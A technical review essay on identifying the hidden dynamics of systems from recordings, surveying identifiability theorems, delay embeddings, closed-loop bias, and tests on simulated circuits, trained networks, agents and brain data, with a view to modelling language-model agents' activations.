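In matrix form, the original rule is A = diag(0.9, 0.5), the change of coordinates T has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the new rule TAT⁻¹ has rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5). The two rules give identical predictions. For example, the original rule takes x = (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.5) after one step. In the new coordinates, the same starting state is (2, 1), and the new rule takes it to (1.4, 0.5), which is the same result because z₁ = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. But a researcher who fitted the original equations would report that the two variables do not interact, while one who fitted the new equations would report that z₂ suppresses z₁.

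Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and no invertible T can change them. Decay times and stability therefore don't depend on the choice of axes, but a coupling or the number of terms in an equation may. This is a problem for SINDy, which looks for equations with few terms. Researchers who apply it to activations usually first reduce them to the directions with the most variance. Rescaling some of the activations before this step would change those directions and therefore the terms that SINDy keeps, even though the language model would be the same.

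A curved change of coordinates can even turn a nonlinear rule into a linear one. For positive x, the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² becomes z(t+1) = 2z(t) when z = log x. Many identifiability theorems are therefore designed to rule out all but *affine* changes, z = Lx + b, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the axes but cannot bend them. Under an affine change, a linear rule stays linear (apart from a possible constant term) and a quadratic one stays quadratic, though individual terms can appear or vanish. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) accordingly compares fitted equations with the true ones only after an affine conversion. Where the true equations are unknown, it judges a model mainly by how well it predicts the response to prescribed inputs.

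### Recovery up to an affine change

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Extracting Governing Equations from Latent Dynamics via Multi-View Contrastive Learning*, prove that noisy, nonlinear recordings can determine a hidden state and its rule up to an affine change. They assume that

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + ε(t)

yᵃ(t) = g(x(t)) + ξᵃ(t), for a = 1, …, V

where the index a labels separate noisy recordings, or views, of the same state. The theorem has the following conditions:

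- The rule f is smooth, has a smooth inverse and stays the same over time, and the system receives no input.
- The noise ε is Gaussian, affects every direction, and has the same covariance at all times and in all states.
- The map g sends different states to clearly different recordings.
- The recording noise ξ is independent of the state and between views, and extreme values are rare.
- The number of views and the length of the recording both tend to infinity.
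- Training reaches a global optimum, the model class is rich enough to contain it, and the learned state and rule settle to a smooth limit.

The learned state is then z = Lx + b for some invertible matrix L, and the learned rule is f̂(z) = L f(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b, which is the true rule in the new coordinates.

The proof relies heavily on the noise being constant, meaning that it displaces the state by the same typical amount everywhere. A curved change of coordinates would stretch this displacement in some places and shrink it in others. The fitted model could not reproduce that variation because it measures distances the same way everywhere.

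Muratore and Mathis turn a model known only up to an affine change of coordinates into a readable formula by searching for the affine change that gives the fewest terms. They tested this on noise-free recordings of the Lorenz system, and supplied the correct number of variables and a library containing all the needed terms. The learned rule had an R² of 99%, but the best result of 200 searches had 12 terms instead of 7, and one of the genuine terms had the wrong sign. The search also relies on the true equations being short in some set of coordinates. Many physical laws are short in this sense, but there is no obvious reason why training a transformer should produce such equations.

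Interventions can determine the axes without this assumption. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas et al., 2026) analyses experiments that set some hidden variables to chosen values and remove their dependence on their own past. In the example above, forcing x₂ to 3 leaves x₁ unaffected at that step but shifts z₁, so only the x coordinates fit an intervention on a single variable.

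Tolle and colleagues note that when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, passive recordings cannot rule out rotations of the axes. They prove that interventions reduce the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the variables, provided that for every pair of variables some intervention sets exactly one of the two. For 40 variables, six well-chosen patterns of intervention could meet this condition, because each variable can be set by a different combination of the six patterns, and there are 64 combinations. The interventions must also be independent of the current state, so an experimenter cannot intervene only when the system seems to need it.

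### When regimes are identifiable

*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) gives conditions under which the dynamics of a system that switches between regimes can be recovered from recordings. The next state may depend only on the present state and the active regime, with Gaussian noise. Each regime's mean and covariance must be *analytic* functions of the state, meaning that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. Any two regimes must differ for at least some states. The map from states to recordings must be piecewise linear and essentially one-to-one, and the researcher must know the distribution of the recording noise. Unlimited data then determine the number of regimes and the rule in each, up to relabelling the regimes and an affine transformation of the state.

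In the logistic map example, two straight-line regimes fit the three transitions as well as one curved rule did. The theorem implies that with a little Gaussian noise in the system and unlimited data, only the curved rule would fit, provided the researcher's model allows curved rules. The theorem doesn't apply if the model allows only linear regimes, because that excludes the true rule.

The theorem also assumes that the state does not influence the switches, which is unrealistic for an agent that changes its approach because a test failed. In *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) allow this influence, but they require that regimes tend to persist and that, for each regime, some possible sequence of states makes it more probable than all the others combined. They acknowledge that researchers cannot verify such assumptions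 when the latent space is unknown, and call this a fundamental limitation.

Identifiability also does not guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the answer. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues warned in 2023 that existing methods were very sensitive to their settings, and that many of them used only some of the available regimes when the data was high-dimensional.

### Delay coordinates

The recovery theorems above require recordings that distinguish between states, which a single activation vector may not do. The standard remedy is to use delay coordinates, which combine the current recording with earlier ones. For example, two successive positions of a pendulum show which way it is swinging, while a single position does not.

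Takens's theorem makes this precise. In the version in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), the possible states form a compact smooth surface of dimension d, φ is the rule that advances the state s by one step, and h is a single measurement. For almost any smooth choice of φ and h, the list

h(s), h(φ(s)), …, h(φ²ᵈ(s))

of 2d + 1 successive measurements is different for every state. Geometry explains the number. A curve in a plane often crosses itself, but in three dimensions a slight nudge removes any crossing. The smooth distortion that the theorem allows preserves the number of resting points but can bend straight lines.

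The theorem requires a deterministic, invertible rule, a state of fixed dimension, and no noise or outside input, but an agent receives input at every turn. Stark's *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* proves one version for systems whose driver (the source of the input) is unknown, and another for experiments in which the researcher knows the driver's state, usually by controlling it. If the driver is unknown, the delays must reconstruct its state too. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* (2025) gives the required number of delays as 2(d₁ + d₂) + 1, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the driver and the driven system. For a coding agent, the driver would include the file system and the user, so the required number of delays would be too large to be practical.

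The version with a known driver is more promising. Stark, Broomhead and Davies (2003), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*, extended the theory to random driving, and *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* explains that the reconstruction then depends on knowing the random sequence. For a language model, the researcher knows this sequence because the transcript contains every sampled token and tool result, which together account for almost everything unpredictable that reaches the cache.

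The size of the state is a more serious obstacle. A full cache in GPT-2-small holds nearly 19 million numbers, so the theorem would require nearly 38 million delays. If the states in real episodes stayed close to a 10-dimensional surface, 21 delays would be enough, but whether they do can only be determined by measurement.

### Inputs that vary enough

A recording can determine the rule only for directions in which the system moves. If the system with matrix diag(0.9, 0.5) starts at (1, 0) and receives no input, x₂ stays at zero. The recording then determines the first column of the matrix, but the two entries in the second column could be anything. Starting at (1, 1) makes both variables move, and two noise-free transitions are enough to determine all four entries.

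Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, work out the general case for linear systems with known inputs. They call the directions that the starting state and the inputs can reach the *visible subspace*. A sufficiently informative experiment uniquely determines the dynamics inside this subspace but does not constrain the dynamics outside it. If the state has n variables and the visible subspace has k dimensions, n(n − k) degrees of freedom in the dynamics matrix remain undetermined. For example, if a model has 40 variables but the recorded episodes cover only 15 directions, 1,000 of the matrix's 1,600 degrees of freedom are undetermined. The fitting algorithm will still assign them values, often with no indication that other values would fit equally well.

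One way to guarantee an informative experiment is to use *persistently exciting* inputs. For a single input recorded in discrete steps, this means that no fixed weighted sum of k + 1 consecutive input values is zero throughout the recording. Sending the same error message at every turn fails this condition, because each input minus the previous one is zero. The recording may still be informative if the starting state sets the system moving in enough directions. Further experiments can help if they push the system in new directions, and only rules consistent with every experiment remain possible.

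The number of experiments required to identify a small rule need not depend on the size of the transformer. *Dynamic models with p parameters are identified by 2p+1 random features* (2026) cites a theorem by Sontag that 2p + 1 generic experiments can distinguish any two settings of p parameters, so 17 would suffice for a rule with eight coefficients. However, the theorem covers only noise-free systems that depend analytically on their parameters. A small rule fitted to activations does not meet the noise-free condition, because everything it omits acts as noise.

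### When the agent's outputs shape its inputs

An agent's commands determine much of what it reads next. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Ordinary regression can give badly biased estimates in a closed loop because the inputs are correlated with the noise.

Suppose y measures how well a coding agent is doing and u measures how much help its user gives, both relative to their averages. Each unit of help improves the agent's progress by one unit, but the user gives more help when progress is poor:

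y = u + v

u = r − 0.5y

Here v is everything else that affects progress, such as the difficulty of the bug, and r is variation in help that is unrelated to progress or difficulty. Solving the equations and regressing y on u gives a slope of

(var r − 0.5 var v) / (var r + 0.25 var v)

If r and v vary equally, the slope is 0.4, well below the true effect of 1. If the user responds only to progress, r is zero and the slope is −2, so help appears harmful. This slope is −1/0.5, where 0.5 is the strength of the user's response, so the regression has recovered the user's behaviour instead of the agent's. *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same limit for linear systems in general, showing that the estimate approaches the negative inverse of the controller when noise dominates.

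A delay in the loop can remove the bias. If the user reacts only to earlier turns, and the noise v is independent from turn to turn, then the help is unrelated to the current noise and regression works. Agents have such delays, because a tool cannot answer a command before the model has written it. But a hard bug stays hard for many turns, so it prompts the user's help and still lowers progress when the help arrives, which brings the bias back. Any lasting influence that the small state z omits can have the same effect.

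The remedy is for the researcher to create r deliberately, by adding random variation to the help and recording it. The covariance of y with r divided by the covariance of u with r is then exactly 1, the true effect, however the user behaves. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in this way, as an *instrumental variable*. The correction is less complete in nonlinear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits the whole loop's response to an outside signal, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

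### Which conditions an experimenter can arrange

**Inputs.** A researcher can choose the inputs as well as log them. For example, the harness could add a hint or a compiler warning to the tool's output at randomly chosen turns. This would supply the independent variation r and keep the input from being the same at every turn. However, fitting a rule requires representing each message as a short vector. Anything the vector leaves out becomes an unobserved input, whose effects can be mistaken for memory.

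**Amount of data.** Muratore and Mathis used runs of 65,536 steps for systems with two or three variables. About 1,100 episodes of 60 turns would match one such run. Repeating a single task may explore only a few directions, but a researcher can vary the task, or save the cache and files at turn 20 and restart from there with different inputs.

**Interventions.** A researcher who can run a model's weights can overwrite its activations, which is close to what Tolle and colleagues require. However, their theorem requires the intervention to cut a variable off from its past, and a transformer may restore the old value from the cached keys and values of earlier tokens, so the researcher would have to edit the cache as well. If a model is available only through a company's interface, a researcher can usually set only the prompts and tool results.

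**Stationarity.** The transformer's exact rule is stationary because the weights do not change during an episode, but the small rule F may not be. A one-line error message could move z a lot when the context holds 5,000 tokens and very little when it holds 100,000, and compaction may change the message's effect again. Researchers can test for this by fitting F separately to early and late turns, or limit the problem by comparing turns with similar context lengths.

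Activations have almost no measurement error, so running the same text again gives practically the same vector, including the detail that z is supposed to leave out. Repeated runs therefore don't supply the independent views that Muratore and Mathis's theorem requires. The randomness comes from sampling tokens, and its size depends on the state, because sampling adds almost none when one token is nearly certain. This violates the assumption of constant noise. Always choosing the most likely token would not fix the problem, because the theorem needs some noise in every direction.

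The theorems assume that the agent has **a small state of fixed size** that evolves by its own rule, and no choice of prompts or interventions can create one. Capping the context, so that old tokens drop out as new ones arrive, could stop the cache from growing, but the cache would still hold millions of numbers or more. If no small state exists, the fitting methods will still produce coefficients and eigenvalues, and the error will show only when the model is used to predict new episodes or the effects of new interventions.

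## Tests on systems whose true dynamics are known

Nobody knows the correct small rule for a real agent, so nobody can check a fitted rule against it. Researchers can make this check on systems they build themselves, and several groups have therefore run identification methods on simulated brains, trained networks and planted state machines.

### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulation of a larval zebrafish, which reflexively turns and swims to follow moving patterns. The simulated circuit has 36 neurons. Eight receive motion signals from the eyes and respond slowly, 24 combine those signals and have no memory of their own, and four command neurons accumulate the result and steer the fish. The researchers recorded every neuron each millisecond under four patterns of motion, for 400,000 samples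 in total. They fitted and tested models on three patterns and held back the fourth. Each fitted model had to run freely for 256 steps, given only the visual input and whether the fish was swimming.

The team first made forecasts from the true equations without the visual input. These forecasts were worse than a baseline that repeats the last recorded value, because the true circuit decays to rest without input, while the fish in the recording was still watching moving stripes. When the team restored the input, the error fell to the level of rounding error. A comparison that leaves out the input can therefore reject the correct model, and the same could happen with an agent if the fitted model does not receive the tool results.

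However, supplying the input was not enough to find the right rule. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeatedly rewrite the code of candidate models, while a search algorithm favoured those with low errors on the three familiar patterns. The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten, but on the fourth pattern its error was thousands of times larger. The researchers had told the language model that the test would include unseen patterns and had asked it for the underlying causal rules, but the search rewarded only accuracy on the familiar patterns.

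To see what had gone wrong, the team calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every unit one step later. The later neurons depend on the early ones in the true circuit, but in the fitted model they depended mostly on their own group's past activity. A model can forecast well this way because the early neurons change slowly. At rest, each moves only 1% of the way towards its target in a millisecond, so the later neurons' next values are nearly the same as their last ones.

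A second search received the circuit's wiring diagram, which showed which connections exist but not their strength or whether they excite or inhibit.

| Error of the best-scoring model | Without the wiring | With the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, familiar patterns (activity runs from 0 to 1) | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Forecasts, new pattern | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Influence of units on one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
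| Return to rest after a disturbance, fish not swimming | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The wiring supplied part of the answer, including the absence of connections among the later neurons, but the second search still had to find which connections excite and which inhibit. It recovered both these signs and the relative strengths of the connections. The advantage also held across the 50 best models from each search, whose median errors on the new pattern were 0.008 without the wiring and 0.0003 with it. Without the wiring, the top-scoring model's error on the new pattern was about 17 times the median of its group, so choosing the model with the best test score made predictions worse here.

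A transformer's architecture shows which layers and tokens feed into which, but not which of 40 summary variables influences which, so a researcher who studies agents has no equivalent of the wiring diagram. The test on a held-back pattern is easier to copy. A researcher could, for instance, fit a model to debugging episodes and test it on episodes of another kind. The zebrafish results also come from favourable conditions, since the team observed every unit and the relevant inputs.

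### Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

When a recurrent network learns a task, the researcher has all its weights but does not know what method it has learned. *Fixed-point analysis*, which Sussillo and Barak introduced in 2013, looks for states in which the network would stay if its input did not change. A network with a single unit shows how it works:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t))

With no input, x stays constant if it starts at 0 or at about ±0.957. The slope of the rule at 0 is 2, so small deviations double at each step. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink quickly. The network can therefore store one bit, as the sign of x. If x is 0.957, a single input of −3 takes it to −0.795, and it then settles at −0.957 without further input.

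For a network with hundreds of units, a computer searches for states that change as little as possible in one step. The eigenvalues of the update rule, linearized around each of these states, then show whether it is stable. Anyone with the weights can check the result by running the network from the claimed fixed point, or close to it, and seeing whether the state stays nearby.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026), which updates the 2025 *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, provides five trained networks as test cases. One network stores three bits. It has eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits. Unstable fixed points lie along the edges, where the state crosses from one combination to another. A second network performs 15 tasks, and in one of these it stores an angle as a position on a ring of fixed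 points.

The analysis works best when inputs stay constant for a while, because a change of input can move the fixed points. A third network controls a simulated arm and receives continuous feedback from it. Versteeg and colleagues say its computation is not yet well understood, even though they know all of its weights. An agent that reads the results of its own commands works in a similar closed loop, though its inputs arrive in discrete batches.

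Versteeg and colleagues tested identification methods by turning the networks' activity into simulated nerve spikes and fitting models to the spikes. A linear model could not reproduce the three-bit memory, because no linear system can have eight isolated fixed points. LFADS and another recurrent model did much better, and their hidden states followed paths close to the true ones.

More flexible models sometimes produced activity with no counterpart in the original network. Versteeg and colleagues detected this by testing how well a linear function of the true state predicted the fitted one. They fitted LFADS models of increasing size to a network that stores a memory in the timing of an oscillation. As size increased, the R² for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while the R² for the fitted state fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fitted states also suggested the wrong mechanism, a memory stored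 in the average level of activity. A researcher who chose the model by its fit to the firing rates would have picked one of the more misleading ones.

LFADS can also attribute the system's own dynamics to outside inputs. When the penalty on inferred inputs was weak, a model of the three-bit network followed nearly the correct path but had no fixed points at the corners of the cube. The inferred inputs produced the motion that the model's own dynamics should have produced. A stronger penalty restored the fixed points, but too strong a penalty made the fit worse. Versteeg and colleagues could find the right setting only because they knew the true inputs.

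Agent researchers can avoid this error by giving the model the logged tool results as inputs, but known inputs can make a poor model look good. On the arm task, even the linear model reproduced the broad shape of the network's activity, because the muscle and visual signals it received already contained much of that structure.

One of the toolkit's measures, *cycle-consistency*, can be computed without knowing the true state. It tests whether the fitted state can be reconstructed from the model's own predicted recordings. If a hidden variable has no effect on those predictions, it can't be reconstructed and the score falls. Across 35 models of the three-bit network, this score closely tracked how well the fitted state matched the true one. The measure could be adapted to activations, although it would miss a variable that affects the predictions but isn't part of the true system.

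*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how a nerve cell fires. The models are given only the injected current and the cell's voltage. The paper concludes that recovering the hidden states accurately does not guarantee that a model has learned the correct mechanism.

### When part of the system is missing

When some variables are not observed, a fitted model can have an attractor that the true system lacks. In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two networks that add up an input over time (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). The first is a line attractor, which holds the total as a position along a line of resting states. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes its signal to the next before fading.

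Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to be line attractors. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier researchers had accepted a ratio of two as enough to identify an approximate line attractor. The chain has no such slow pattern, but a model with few variables cannot form a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only by making one of its patterns decay slowly.

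Two neurons are enough to show the effect:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 4x₁ + noise

Without input, each neuron's activity decays with a time constant of 1. Suppose a researcher records only x₂ and fits the rule dx₂/dt = −cx₂ + noise. When x₂ is high, x₁ is usually high too and keeps pushing x₂ up, so x₂ seems to decay slowly. If the noise in the two neurons is independent and equally strong, the formula Qian and colleagues derive gives c = 1/9 with unlimited data, or a time constant of 9. The fitted rule predicts that 37% of a deviation in x₂ will remain after 9 units of time, but on average only 0.1% does. Refitting the model over a longer lag would expose the error.

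In an agent, the newest token's vector could correspond to x₂ and the cache to x₁. If the model keeps retrieving the same instruction from the cache, a rule fitted to the vectors alone could make the vector appear to have a long memory of its own. Perturbing the vector could show that it doesn't, because the change would fade quickly while the instruction stayed in the cache.

Qian and colleagues found that partial recording produced no spurious attractors in networks with symmetric connections, and that a real line attractor still appeared as a line attractor. In nonlinear networks, however, the fitted models could have stable fixed points or cycles that the original lacked. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that very sparse sampling can also make the reconstructed dynamics vary widely around the true dynamics, even when the researcher knows exactly how each recorded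 neuron relates to the hidden state.

Das and Fiete studied the related problem of inferring connections between neurons from their activity. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that estimates for strongly recurrent networks are biased no matter how much data there is, even when every neuron is recorded. The typical error is to infer connections that don't exist, which Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes to a mismatch between the fitted model and the rule that produced the data. As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network with a simple input and recording it while it is far from its usual state.

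In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard techniques for analysing neural data to a microprocessor. Lueckmann and colleagues note that this study showed such techniques can fail to recover a chip's known logic. Likewise, complete access to a language model's parts does not guarantee that an analysis will find the variables that explain it.

### A hidden state machine in an agent's task

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether a trained agent's activations contain the state of its task, a question that comes before any fitting. The task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, either the agent or the environment, chosen at random, picks the symbol. The agent sees every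 symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even.

Since Allchin knows the automaton, the best possible score is easy to calculate. An agent that controls half the steps controls the last step half the time, and can then always win if it knows the state. When it doesn't control the last step, it wins half the time, so the best average score is 0.75. Random play scores 0.5, which is 67% of the optimum, so an agent at that level has not learned anything useful.

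Allchin trains a linear probe to read the true state from the network's activations. Its score, called *recovery*, is

(accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the commonest state) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the commonest state)

A low score could mean that the network is too small, so Allchin also trains the same architecture directly to output the state, which it does almost perfectly. Poor recovery in an agent trained by reward therefore means that the agent didn't learn to track the state well, even though its network was large enough to do so.

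In the main experiment, Allchin trained a small recurrent network five times on each of 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, called *permutation automata*, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same next state, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears, as in parity. Average recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of these 103 automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. A nonlinear probe gave the same count of 86, and probing the networks during random play raised it to 93. Most permutation automata also fell below any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Merging states that make no difference to optimal play did not change any automaton's classification.

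Most of the networks that failed to learn the state also earned little reward. Of the 106 failures, only two reached 85% of the optimal score. But a readable state doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it. On a task that requires the sequence to end in 1000, the probe read the state well, but the agent earned only 41% of the optimal reward.

Allchin's preliminary language model tests used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The models had to choose each symbol without writing any reasoning first. In the tasks below, the symbols form a binary number, and the state is its remainder after division by 3, 5 or 7. Allchin fine-tuned the models to report the state and measured recovery at three sequence lengths, called horizons. The ranges cover four model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

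| Divisor | 8 symbols | 16 symbols | 24 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
| 5 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| 7 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

Recovery fell steeply as the horizon grew on all three tasks, and at 24 symbols the largest model was hardly better than the smallest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Allchin treats the figures as results of this fine-tuning, not as the models' limit. The models are small and old, and a current agent could keep a running count in its written reasoning, where anyone could read it.

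The decline means that the vector at the point of decision did not contain the remainder in a form the probe could read. The models had not lost the information, because every symbol was still in the cache. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use that vector as the state, because the probe was trained on the correct answers and a system identification method would have to find the variable without them.

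Allchin also trained the 3-billion-parameter version by reward on the divisor-7 task with eight symbols. Five of six runs briefly neared the optimal score, but four of those then collapsed below random play. In one collapsed model, the probe still identified the state with 78% accuracy, although the reward was 6% of the optimum.

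## The record on brain recordings

Neuroscientists were fitting dynamical models to recordings long before anyone tried this on language models. They face a similar problem, with many recorded variables, outside inputs, and an unknown rule that may be much smaller than the system. Since nobody knows the true rule for a brain, researchers can test a fitted model by whether it predicts recordings that were not used to fit it, or by whether it predicts what happens when an experimenter changes the activity directly. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because a variable can predict activity without causing it. Most of the evidence from brains is of the first kind, but a few studies have provided the second.

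### LFADS on motor cortex

In *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders*, Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues (2018) trained LFADS on recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey's motor and premotor cortex, which control movement. The monkey made about 2,300 reaches of 108 types, some straight and some curved. LFADS received only the spikes from 800 milliseconds of each reach and no information about the movement. The researchers measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the hand's velocity from the model's firing rates, and compared the results with those from simpler methods of reducing noise in the spikes.

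| Data given to the decoder | Average R² for hand velocity |
|---|---|
| Firing rates from LFADS | 0.90 |
| Gaussian process factor analysis, which finds a few smoothly changing factors | 0.69 |
| Smoothed spikes | 0.66 |
| Raw spike counts | 0.34 |

LFADS did better with only 25 to 50 neurons than the other methods did with all 202. The important comparison is with factor analysis, in the second row, because it also reduces the activity to a few variables but assumes only that they change smoothly. Assuming that they follow a rule raised the score by another 0.21.

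These scores measure reconstruction, not forecasting, and show how well LFADS separates signal from the randomness of individual spikes. Activations have almost no measurement noise, so this separation would be much less useful for a language model.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the rule itself. Pandarinath and colleagues divided the reaches into 19 groups by direction, trained 19 models without one group each, and tested each model on the group left out of its training. The model's rule produced activity with the same overall pattern as before, although it had never been fitted to reaches in that direction. But the encoder still computed each starting state from the whole new trial, so the starting state may have contained information about later parts of the trial.

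*BrainWideBench* includes a forecasting test on recordings from mice making visual decisions. Models must predict the last 200 milliseconds of each window from what came before. The score, D², is a version of R² for spike counts, and even a perfect model would fall well short of 1 because individual spikes are partly random. LFADS, which has an explicit rule for how its state changes, scored 0.144, and an autoencoder scored 0.037. NDT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording and has no such rule, did slightly better than LFADS, at 0.158. The explicit rule appears to have helped on a second task, inferring the activity of hidden neurons from that of the others, where LFADS beat NDT by 0.176 to 0.132.

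### Loops in the worm's nervous system

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a microscope can record many of them at once. In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, Brennan and Proekt (2019) found that the worm's neural activity travels around a few loops. Their model uses just two variables, the current loop and the position along it, to predict when the next movement command will come, up to 30 seconds ahead.

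The model also works on worms whose recordings were not used to build it, even though individual neurons behave differently from one worm to the next. This is encouraging for attempts to summarise an agent in a few variables, because it suggests that a coarse description can apply across individuals even when the details differ.

Fieseler, Zimmer and Kutz (2020) fitted a single linear rule to the whole recording, using a version of dynamic mode decomposition that allows for inputs. A linear rule cannot switch between several stable patterns by itself, so they added brief control signals, which they inferred from the same data. With these signals the model reconstructed the recorded activity better than a plain linear model, but the signals account for most of the worm's transitions between behaviours, and the fitted rule alone cannot predict when they will arrive. The earlier activity of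 particular neurons predicted some of the transitions, which suggests that part of the "input" belongs to the worm's own dynamics.

### Linear models of the resting brain

In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) tested many researchers' assumption that good models of the whole brain must be nonlinear because individual neurons are strongly nonlinear. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, from 700 resting people and recordings from electrodes inside the skull from another 122. They fitted linear models, neural networks, models based on brain physiology and several other types, and compared their one-step predictions on held-out data from the same person.

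Linear models that predict the next value from past values did best on both kinds of data and were at least ten times faster to fit than the nonlinear models. On the MRI data, the latest one or two values held nearly all the useful information. On the electrode recordings, predictions kept improving with up to about 100 past values, which cover only 0.2 seconds.

The study's "no change" baseline may be its most useful part for other fields. On the electrode recordings, this baseline had a median R² above 97%, because the samples were only about two milliseconds apart. A neural network did equally well, but its score would look excellent if reported alone. On the MRI data, the same type of network had a median R² of about 14% and did worse than the baseline.

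Nozari and colleagues also checked whether the models' errors were random. If a model has captured all the dynamics, its past errors should not help predict its next one. Every model failed this test, including the best linear ones, so all left some structure unexplained.

Why would a system made of nonlinear parts look linear? Nozari and colleagues give four reasons, and demonstrate each with simulations:

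- **Averaging over space.** An MRI signal combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons. In one simulation, each unit's output was a strongly curved function of its input, but the relationship between the average input and the average output was nearly a straight line with as few as five independent units. Realistic spiking neurons needed more, though never more than 10,000.
- **Averaging over time.** Blood oxygen changes slowly, so each measurement blends activity from several moments. This has a similar effect.
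- **Measurement noise.** When noise is as strong as the signal, it can hide a curve completely.
- **Too little data.** With about 1,000 samples, their best nonlinear method could not beat a linear one once there were 40 or more variables, even without any noise.

The first reason follows from the central limit theorem. Averages over many independent units are close to normally distributed, and when two variables are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line.

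The same effects could arise in work on agents. A researcher who averages activations over the tokens in a turn may remove the nonlinearity before fitting anything. The fourth reason is a bigger concern, since 40 variables and 1,000 transitions would be a typical dataset for a small study on the turn clock. A linear model could perform best on such a dataset simply because it has too little data to fit anything else.

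The finding is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Nozari and colleagues could compute the best possible predictor, linear or nonlinear, only for small problems such as predicting one brain region from another. The linear model matched it on those problems, but for the whole brain they could only compare the models they had. Their main comparison used one-step predictions, which are weak evidence about long-run behaviour. *Dynamic sensitivity analysis* (2022) argues that linear models can match the average correlations between brain regions but may miss how these correlations change over time.

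Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted nonlinear models with hundreds of brain regions to individual people's MRI recordings, and they interpret the results as evidence for nontrivial attractors rather than random fluctuation around one resting state. Both findings could be correct. If the brain rarely moves between attractors, a linear model could predict nearly every time step well and still be wrong about where the activity ends up. However, finding attractors in a fitted model does not prove that the brain has them.

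### Transfer to other animals, sessions and tasks

A rule that describes a brain area should hold on later days, and ideally in other animals. Pandarinath and colleagues tested whether one rule could hold across days, using 44 sessions with one monkey over 162 days. Each session recorded different neurons. They trained one LFADS model on all the sessions, which shared a single rule, and fitted a separate translation between the rule's variables and each session's neurons. The model's factors predicted the monkey's hand movements better than those of models trained on single sessions, raising R² by 0.22 on average. The same rule therefore worked across five months, with a new translation for each session.

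*BrainWideBench* trains current models on 126 mice and tests them on another 13, but the forecasting models must still be calibrated on part of each new session first. Training on many animals helped only sometimes. One transformer's forecasting score rose to 0.177, above every model trained on a single session, while another reached 0.131, below LFADS.

The benchmark also had a problem within sessions, which last about 1.4 hours on average. The original plan was to fit models to the beginning of a session and test them on the end. This was so hard that the scores barely distinguished the models, possibly because the recording probe drifts and stops picking up the same neurons. The forecasting task instead uses alternating five-minute blocks, so that the training data come from the whole session. The scores above therefore do not show that a model fitted early in a recording will work later.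 Recording an agent's activations involves no probe that can drift, but the agent's context grows throughout an episode, and mixing early and late turns in the training data could hide a similar failure.

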